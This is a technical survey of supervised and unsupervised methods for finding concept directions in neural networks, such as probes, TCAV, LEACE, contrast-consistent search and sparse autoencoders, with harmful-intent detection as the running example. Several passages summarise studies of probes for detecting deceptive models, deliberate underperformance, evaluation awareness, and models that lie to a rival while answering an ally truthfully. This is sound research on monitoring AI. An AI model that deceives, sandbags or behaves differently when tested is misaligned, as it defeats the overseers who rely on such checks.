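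In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference in means with linear probes on image classifiers, in cases where they knew the concept's true direction. For example, they added a timestamp to medical images and recorded how the activation changed. In every convolutional layer of one network and on all three datasets, the difference in means was closer to the true direction than the probe's weights were, but the probe separated the examples better. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to detect harmful requests in prompts like the training examples, while the difference in means is the more natural first choice for steering.

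### Testing whether a concept affects the output

To test whether a network's output depends on a concept, Kim and colleagues designed TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A concept activation vector is the direction v perpendicular to the boundary of a linear classifier that separates the concept's examples from random ones. For an input in some output class, such as a photograph of a zebra, the test computes the sensitivity

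S = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activation) · v,

which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along v. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which S is positive. If S is positive for 180 of 200 zebra photographs and v stands for "striped", the score is 0.9.

Even a random set of pictures gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random negatives, and accept a concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. The results agreed with common sense in several cases, such as "red" for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. But a score near 1 doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, because the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities.

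The result also depends on which estimator produced v. In the two-axis example, suppose the score for some class is 0.5h₁ + h₂. Strengthening the concept moves the activation along (1, 0) and raises the score by 0.5 per unit. Along the classifier's direction (1, −0.8), the sensitivity is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with the difference in means and 0 with the classifier, for the same network and concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues accordingly use reading directions to locate a concept in an image and writing directions to test its influence.

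Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for both detection and steering. Each token gets a score, ReLU(w·h), which is the projection with negative values set to zero. The method averages the k highest scores in the text and adds that multiple of w to every activation:

new h = h + (average of the k highest scores) × w.

With k = 2 and token scores of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0, ReFT-r1 adds 3w at every token, because the top two scores average 3. Training adjusts w so that the altered model assigns a high probability to example responses that contain the concept, which favours directions that change what the model writes. A penalty on scores outside the top k, here the 0.5, pushes the score towards zero on most tokens. A logistic probe is not trained to change the model's output, so nothing in its training makes it good for steering. In the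 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, ReFT-r1 was competitive at both detecting concepts and steering.

### Removing a concept and transplanting its value

Another way to find out whether a network depends on a concept is to erase the information and see what changes. *LEACE* (2023) proves when such an erasure is complete for linear classifiers: no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same in every class. The method then makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that produces equal averages. It rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions, removes the part that correlates with the labels, and undoes the rescaling:

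r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − average h),

where W rescales, P projects onto the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

In the two-axis example, this means reading the concept with (1, −0.8) and subtracting the result along (1, 0). A centred activation (h₁, h₂) becomes (0.8h₂, h₂), so axis 1 keeps only the part of its value that axis 2 predicts, which is unrelated to the concept. Deleting the activation's component along the classifier's own direction works much worse. The class averages still differ, and a new linear classifier reaches an AUROC of about 0.75.

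Even when positive and negative examples have equal averages, a nonlinear classifier can still tell them apart, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain informative when measured by AUROC. If the positive examples score −1, −1 and 2 and the negative ones all score 0, both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.33, or 0.67 with the sign reversed. For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE also removes at most one direction, and it equalises the averages over the whole dataset, not within each subgroup. If harmful intent moves activations one way in French prompts and the opposite way in English ones, the overall averages can already be equal while a classifier for French prompts works well.

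Distributed alignment search looks for the part of the activation that the network uses as a variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the network's computation, written as a small causal model. The method runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and compares the new output with the causal model's prediction for the same swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two agree.

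One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "both inputs are 1". It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees and outputs yes if the sum of its two neurons exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives neuron values of about (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should act like changing the first input to 1, so the network should output yes. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and it outputs no. Rotating the values back by 20 degrees before the swap and forward again after it gives a sum of 1.88, so the network outputs yes. Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent, using the causal model's predictions as the training signal. The original method needed a manual search for the number of dimensions to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a later version that learns that number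 too.

A subspace can agree perfectly with a variable in every swap without representing that variable. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". They found a subspace that behaved in every swap like the variable "the first word implies the second", but it held the identities of the two words and not the relation between them. In a different network, trained to compare two pairs of objects, the variables for "these two are the same" could not be split into the identities of the individual objects.

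### When the labels track something else

Every method so far relies on the labels, which can easily coincide with another property, such as the full stops that Llorente-Saguer removed before looking for harmful intent. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines probes that seem to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and concludes that the format of the questions is enough to separate the three perfectly. The paper recommends subtracting the part of the activations that format predicts and retraining the probe on the rest, but warns that this may remove real signal. If each kind of reasoning comes from only one source, no statistical correction can separate the effect of reasoning from that of format, and the analyst needs new examples with a common format.

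Probes for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, have a similar weakness. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates the layout typical of benchmarks from the context in which a prompt appears, and finds signs that the probes track the layout. The experiments used linear probes on one eight-billion-parameter model, so they don't rule out that models represent the concept in some other form. But they do make high probe accuracy on ordinary test sets weaker evidence that models represent the concept.

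A probe may also fail on new data even when the activations contain a direction that would have worked. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. When restricted to 8 to 15 selected principal components of the role-playing activations, a probe trained only on role-playing nearly matched one trained on the new scenarios. Selecting those components required labels from the new scenarios, so the result shows where the problem lies but doesn't offer a fix to someone without such labels.

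"Deception" may also be too broad for one direction. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of contrasting instructions and found that the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain depends on choosing the probes after seeing the results, although experiments with synthetic data suggest it is achievable when the type of deception is known in advance. Harmful intent, which covers fraud, stalking and bomb-making, could easily be too broad for one direction as well.

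### When the probe does the work

Even with clean labels, a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Then they assigned each word a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained probes of the same design to predict those tags. Because the tags are random, a probe can only succeed by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

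A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

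The check assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags, but they contain word identity, which does. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the same paper pointed the other way. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for doubt, not proof that a representation is missing. Barez and colleagues similarly say that it leaves open whether the probe used the property or something spurious.

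Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

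### Information that the network does not use

Even a selective probe may read information that the network never uses. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports a case in which a 14-billion-parameter model was given sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader has to work out who is leaving. A probe on the activations was right every time, but the model's answers were right only 79.2% of the time. Applying the model's final output step directly to the activations also gave 79.2%. The activations contained the information needed to correct the remaining answers, but the output step did not use it.

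In small models, researchers can use tasks with a known algorithm to check whether a model uses the information a probe finds. To continue a string of nested brackets, a model has to identify which open bracket to close next. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read this from the activations, along with nesting depth and a measure of distance. Removing the directions for depth and distance hardly affected performance, while cutting the attention link to the relevant bracket destroyed it. The interventions differ in kind, so the sizes of their effects are not strictly comparable, but the near-zero effect of removing the directions suggests that the model made little use of them.

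Probes can find a concept where it has no causal effect, and miss it where it has one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could recover the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a part of the network is irrelevant to the concept.

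Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into latents, then ranked the latents once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes in them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers between "true" and "false". Removing 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random ones flipped 1%.

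Some of that gap arises because the latents in the first group were chosen for their effect on the answer. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on one half of the statements and measured their effects on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The latents that matter only to the probe still had more effect than random ones, so the probe was picking up something relevant. But the experiment shows that inspecting a probe's largest weights is not enough to identify the causes of the behaviour.

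### Correlated concepts and missing ones

When analysts estimate directions for several concepts, those that occur together tend to get similar directions. Suppose that a network represents "beard" along (1, 0) and "necktie" along (0, 1). Half of the people in a collection of pictures have beards, and 80% of them also wear neckties, compared with 20% of the rest. The difference in means for "beard" is then (1, 0.6), because people with beards wear neckties more often, and for "necktie" it is (0.6, 1). The cosine similarity of the two estimates is 0.88, although the network represents the concepts at right angles, which would give a similarity of 0. Steering along the estimated "necktie" direction would therefore also add beards. Balancing the examples so that half of the people with beards and half of those without wear neckties would solve the problem, if enough such pictures exist.

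Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this pattern in real photographs of celebrities and tried to correct it without collecting new data. They estimate all the directions together and minimise

(error of the individual directions) + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where the rows of C are the directions, CCᵀ lists their cosine similarities, and I is the table for directions at right angles. The directions became almost perfectly orthogonal, with only a small loss of AUROC. A very large α would give arbitrary orthogonal directions that no longer match their concepts. The AUROC can't fully settle whether the corrected directions are the right ones, since a direction that mixes beards and neckties also scores well on photographs in which they go together. Some concepts may also truly overlap inside the network. Kim and colleagues consider it natural that brown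 hair and black hair have related directions, and forcing those apart would misrepresent the network.

A supervised estimator can only measure a concept that someone thought to label. A probe for harmful intent gives each prompt one score, so it misses new forms of misuse that score low. More labels are cheap to produce. Wu and colleagues had a language model write examples for less than $0.00006 each, and they released data for 16,000 concepts. Adding a concept to a set of supervised directions also does not require retraining the others. But this approach still needs a list of concepts, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents.

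## Why an unsupervised direction is not an estimate of a given concept

Labelled examples tie a difference in means to harmful intent, but nothing ties PCA or a sparse autoencoder to it. This is the starting point of a four-step argument for the claim by Naowarat and colleagues that unsupervised methods cannot analyse a given concept:

1. The objective of an unsupervised method never mentions the concept.
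2. Many different sets of directions can fit the same activations equally well.
3. So nothing guarantees that any learned direction represents the concept.
4. Linking a direction to the concept takes labelled examples or a person's judgement, and both are forms of supervision.

The concept plays no part in an unsupervised method's objective. Suppose two analysts share one file of prompts, and one wants to study harmful intent while the other wants to study the use of French. If they both run PCA on the activations, they get the same components in the same order, whereas computing a difference in means gives them different directions because their labels differ. If a component matches harmful intent, the match comes from the data and the objective, not from the analyst's choice of concept.

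A method can fail to find the concept even if its objective has only one best answer. PCA usually has only one, yet in the earlier two-axis example its leading component tracked prompt length. And if many dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, a good fit can't show that any one of them has found the properties the network represents, including harmful intent.

The argument supports the claim that, without labelled examples or someone's judgement, nobody can tell which direction in an unsupervised dictionary represents a given concept, or whether any does. It does not prove that the dictionary can never contain the concept. In the prompt-length example, the concept was PCA's second component. A weaker claim is that the best direction in the dictionary, even when chosen with labels, works worse than one from a supervised estimator. Only experiments can decide that, because a direction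 without a guarantee may still be a good one.

### Equally good decompositions

Take the factorisation A ≈ UVᵀ again, with the directions in V and the weights in U, and let R be a rotation, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

(UR)(VR)ᵀ = URRᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ.

The rotated directions, with weights rotated to match, give exactly the same reconstruction. Reconstruction error therefore can't be used to choose between the two sets unless the method restricts U or V in some other way.

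Suppose that activations have two entries, z₁ for harmful intent and z₂ for formality. The two are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An analyst could describe the same activations with

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are the scores along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). These scores also rebuild every activation perfectly, and they too are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. PCA can't choose between the two pairs, because the variance is 1 in every direction. But the choice matters a great deal for the concept. If a prompt counts as harmful whenever z₁ is above zero, the direction for z₁ has an AUROC of 1. Each rotated direction reaches only 0.83, after reversing the sign of u₂, because half of its variance comes from formality.

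*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a much more general version. It calls a representation disentangled if changing one of the factors behind the data changes only one entry of the representation. For any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions turn the factors into new ones with the same distribution, although almost everywhere each new factor depends on all the old ones. A model that uses the old factors and a model that uses the new ones can therefore predict identical data. A representation learned from the data alone can't be disentangled with respect to both sets. The functions need not be rotations, so the theorem also applies when the cloud of data points isn't round.

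Locatello and colleagues point out that the task may still be possible despite the theorem, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit if its assumptions match that structure. To test how well existing assumptions worked, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images with known factors, using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed.

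Locatello and colleagues also did not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably track disentanglement. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another in only 59.3% of trials. These models were small image autoencoders without a sparsity constraint, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. But an analyst who has trained several dictionaries has the same problem choosing the one that isolates harmful intent.

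### What sparsity can settle

A sparse autoencoder adds an assumption, absent from the example with harmful intent and formality, that only a few latents are active at once. Suppose that each prompt has harmful intent or formality but never both, so that every activation looks like (3, 0) or (0, 2). The original directions rebuild (3, 0) with a single weight of 3. The rotated ones need two weights, 2.12 and −2.12, whose absolute values sum to 4.24. Both a limit on the number of active directions and an L1 penalty therefore favour the original pair.

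Under suitable conditions, sparsity is enough to determine the whole dictionary. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) consider activations built from m directions with at most k of them active at a time. They require that no two different codes with k or fewer active directions produce the same activation, and that the data contain enough different combinations of active directions. Any other dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every activation exactly from at most k directions must contain the same directions, apart from their order and scale. This holds even when there are more directions than dimensions, as in superposition.

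The theorem's guarantee can require far more data than anyone could collect. If the active weights are random, k + 1 samples for each possible combination of k directions are enough. That is 3 × 6 = 18 samples for 4 directions with 2 active, but about 10⁵³ for 3,200 directions with 20 active. Fewer may well be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not a minimum.

Later theorems relax some of the conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown. According to the 2025 paper, isolating individual features becomes much harder, and sometimes impossible, when its conditions fail. A sparse autoencoder still returns a reconstruction when its assumptions are wrong, as Shi and colleagues point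 out, so an analyst may not notice the failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists as an open question which assumptions about the data and the network would make a sparse autoencoder's dictionary unique.

Even a unique dictionary may not determine which latents are active. Suppose the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and up to two can be active at once. The activation (1, 1) is then either the sum of the first two directions or about 1.41 times the third. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the data equally well and still activate different latents on some inputs. Using a latent as a detector relies on when it is active, so a stable set of directions is not enough.

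Nelson and colleagues also find conditions under which both the directions and the codes are nearly unique. Latents that are active together must have nearly perpendicular directions, and no two latents may always be active together. In their experiments, the learned dictionaries came close enough to meeting the condition on angles. But the condition on co-occurrence is a real restriction for a given concept. If every harmful request in the training text is also an instruction, the activations provide no evidence for separating "harmful" from "instruction".

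Nelson and colleagues use "identifiable" to mean that independent training runs produce nearly the same dictionary and codes. They describe this as a prerequisite for recovering a network's true concepts. Nobody can check that recovery directly without knowing what those concepts are.

### A test with known features

Researchers can check recovery directly if they make the activations themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so that the dictionary had the right size and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's writing direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

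When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good reconstruction. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation left less room for alternative solutions than the softer constraints of the other designs.

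They also ran a more realistic version in which a few features were common and most were rare, with frequencies ranging from about 6% of activations to about 3 in a million. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Comparing the four dictionaries by variance explained would therefore not have revealed that TopK's had about five times as many correct features.

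The features the dictionaries recovered were almost exclusively the most common ones, as expected from the earlier calculation about the limited number of latents. In this experiment, the most common 8% of features each appear in more than about 1 in 35 activations, and the most common 43% in more than about 1 in 1,100. A concept like harmful intent, which is probably rare in ordinary text, could easily fall below both thresholds.

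The artificial data differ from real activations in ways that could make recovery easier or harder. Their features occurred independently, whereas real features are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. But the artificial data also had unusually few dimensions for their features, which could make recovery harder than in real models. Hillar and Sommer cite a standard result that recovering a code, even with a known dictionary, takes at least C × k log(m/k) dimensions, for some constant C. With 20 active features out of 3,200, k log(m/k) is about 102, slightly more than the 100 dimensions available. For the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, it is about 980, and the activations have 2,304 dimensions. The recovery rates therefore can't be carried over to real models. TopK's lead can't be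 either, because it disappeared when the team compared dictionaries trained on real activations with partly random controls.

Sparsity can therefore determine the right directions in favourable cases, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that a case is favourable. Even perfect recovery would leave an analyst with 3,200 unnamed directions. Korznikov and colleagues could count the correct ones because they had made the features themselves. In a real network, an analyst has no such list of features and needs examples of harmful intent to find its direction.

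### An objective written for one concept

An unsupervised objective might single out a concept by specifying a property that only this concept has. The argument doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the objective has nothing to do with the concept. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) tried this approach for truth. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

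CCS starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The network processes both versions. To remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

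loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the questions. The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term rules out the trivial solution of answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give zero.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over ten question sets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Including wrong answers to earlier questions in the prompt substantially misled only one model. The accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

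Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which of the two groups of answers is "true". A probe that is right 71% of the time has the same loss as it would with its answers swapped, when it would be wrong 71% of the time. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, although they also describe a way to identify the "true" group in principle by combining statements with "and".

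A more serious problem is that a probe can minimize the loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. They also proved that for any probe, even one that doesn't reach the minimum, and any way of classifying the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that classifies them that way.

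Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist. They don't show that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A direction for "even number of letters" alone would not be enough, because both versions of a question would get the same score. The probe needs a direction for the combination "even and answered Yes, or odd and answered No", which a network may not represent.

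Experiments showed that networks do represent some irrelevant combinations of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. They tested CCS, PCA and k-means on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. All three methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but with them accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

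The same thing happened with a more natural distraction. When the prompts said at random that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They may not have detected an opinion as such, since Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe could be checking only whether the word for Alice's view matches the word for the proposed answer. Logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

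In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then also gave wrong answers about companies but still did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly remained accurate. So unsupervised methods don't always learn the distracting feature, but an analyst without labels can't tell when they have.

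Even if a network has only a few features that behave like truth, and researchers could list them all, they would need some evidence about truth from outside the method to pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are only a few, since predicting text from the internet requires keeping track of what many different groups and people believe.

The special loss also seems to add little. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agree more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. They also cite an analysis of the original results in which PCA on the same pairs was 97–98% as effective as CCS. The method's success therefore depends mostly on the pairs of texts, which the analyst writes before training so that they differ in whether they are true. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise notes that even CCS needs a data set with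 clear positive and negative cases. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) finds that the data sets on which CCS is unreliable do not isolate a single contrasting feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the method's assumption that, once the difference in wording is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is the network's knowledge.

### Stating the concept in words

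More recent methods give the model a description of the concept in place of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, present a language model with a claim followed by "I think this Claim is" and let it fill in "True" or "False". Their method, internal coherence maximisation, then searches for the set of answers with the highest value of

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each answer given all the others) − (number of contradictory pairs).

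The sum is high if the model can predict each answer from the rest, which suggests that the answers all follow a single rule. Giving every claim the same answer would also make the answers predictable, so the score subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as marking two different solutions to a problem as correct. The search starts from about eight random answers and adds or revises one at a time. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the resulting answers.

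On common misconceptions and school mathematics, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The model was 80% accurate at telling from blog posts which of two authors was male, compared with about 60% for people. These results show that an analyst can sometimes get a good classifier for a given concept without labelling any examples, but the analyst still supplies the concept through the wording of the question. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the whole training process of such methods as semi-supervised.

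Describing a concept in words works only if the model already connects those words with the concept the analyst means. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their prompt asked which poem was better but didn't mention the sun, and the method did no better than chance. They designed the test to make success impossible, but a company's policy on harmful requests could contain a rule that is just as hard to guess from the phrase "harmful request".

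Even when a prompt clearly describes the intended concept, a method may pick out a more prominent property instead. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA, a simpler relative of Wen and colleagues' method, and probes trained on labels from an easier task. One data set contained political statements, each labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's answers fitted political leaning better when the prompt asked about leaning, and almost every method's answers still did when the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions.

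Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features to solutions of school mathematics problems, and the more prominent features seemed to lower accuracy more. Having a character agree with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2.

The methods also did poorly on rare concepts. In a test on computer commands, they had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on a set in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. None of the methods that used only unlabelled examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labels from a different task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed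 in practice, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no labels to check the results.

Labels can leave the same ambiguity if the examples are badly chosen. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models that give true answers to an ally and false ones to a rival. In conversations with the ally, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so training a probe for truth is the same calculation as training one for the model's answer. A probe trained only on these conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in conversations with the rival, an almost perfect ranking in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. The analyst could fix the problem by adding labelled examples in which the true answer and the model's answer differ.

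### The network's concepts and the analyst's

A latent that doesn't match harmful intent may still match something the network uses. A commenter made this objection to Smith and colleagues' post on detecting harmful intent, in which single latents did worse than a linear probe. The commenter suggested that the sparse autoencoder might have found "schmarmful intent", a concept that has a 0.98 correlation with harmful intent as the test data define it. If so, interpretability research should care about the network's version rather than the test data's. The comment compares this to a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour, "schmonor". The general can better predict what the troops will do by understanding schmonor than by relying on his or her own idea of honour.

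If half of all prompts are harmful and half are schmarmful, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two concepts differ on one prompt in a hundred. Few test sets would reveal this difference unless somebody had collected the prompts on which the concepts differ. A supervised probe would also miss it, because its labels record what people consider harmful. Truth raises a similar problem, since according to Farquhar and colleagues there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* lists as an advantage of CCS that it doesn't assume the model's truth values agree with human ones.

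Smith and colleagues are unsure whether networks have a set of "true concepts" at all. They say the network may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the probe may combine many other concepts while the sparse autoencoder works as intended. Or the network may represent the concept and the sparse autoencoder may have failed to learn it. In either case, they count the result against sparse autoencoders for practical purposes, because people care about detecting harmful intent. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that such tests don't show whether a decomposition is clear or complete. Marks argued that even with a perfect decomposition, a classifier that uses only a few latents might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

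A mismatch is therefore a finding about the network only if there is evidence that the network uses the latent's concept. A suitable test, proposed by the commenter, is to predict the network's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it. If the latent predicts refusals better than the human labels do, schmarmful intent is a plausible description of what the network responds to. If it doesn't, the mismatch may come from the dictionary. In the experiment with artificial activations, most designs missed nearly all the features even though every feature was an exact direction. Without labelled examples of harmful intent, nobody would notice the mismatch.

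The commenter also concedes that understanding schmonor may not help a general who needs the troops to fight with honour. A company that has to block harmful requests is in a similar position. Its policy defines what counts as harmful, and a perfect detector for schmarmful intent would make mistakes on exactly the requests where the two concepts differ.

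## What goes wrong when a latent is matched to a given concept

An analyst who wants to detect harmful intent with an existing dictionary has to find the latent that fits best. One way is to search the written labels for words such as "harmful" or "illegal". This takes seconds if someone has already published labels, and it needs no examples. The other way is to run the network on prompts with and without the concept, and to rank the latents by how differently they respond. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give each latent i the score

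|average of zᵢ with the concept − average of zᵢ without it|,

keep the k latents with the highest scores, and train a classifier on those. With k = 1, the classifier tests a single latent.

Negative examples matter because a latent with a high average on harmful prompts may have high values on every kind of prompt. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed the 80 latents with the highest average values for each of four parts of speech. In a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, about 18% of the latents on any list were on all four. The overlap was about 38% for the network's own neurons, so the dictionary reduced it but did not eliminate it.

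The difference in averages can also mislead. Suppose latent A is 100 on one harmful prompt in twenty and 0 on all other prompts, while latent B is 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one. The difference is 5 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Yet B's AUROC is 1 and A's is only 0.525, because A is 0 on most harmful prompts as well as on all harmless ones.

With few examples, some latents will also rank highly by chance. If a latent's values are pure noise, the probability that they perfectly separate ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones, in either direction, is 2 in 184,756. A dictionary of 131,072 such latents would contain, on average, about 1.4 that separate the prompts perfectly by chance. Real latents are zero on most prompts, which lowers the number, but the analyst still needs to test the chosen latent on new examples.

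### No latent for the concept

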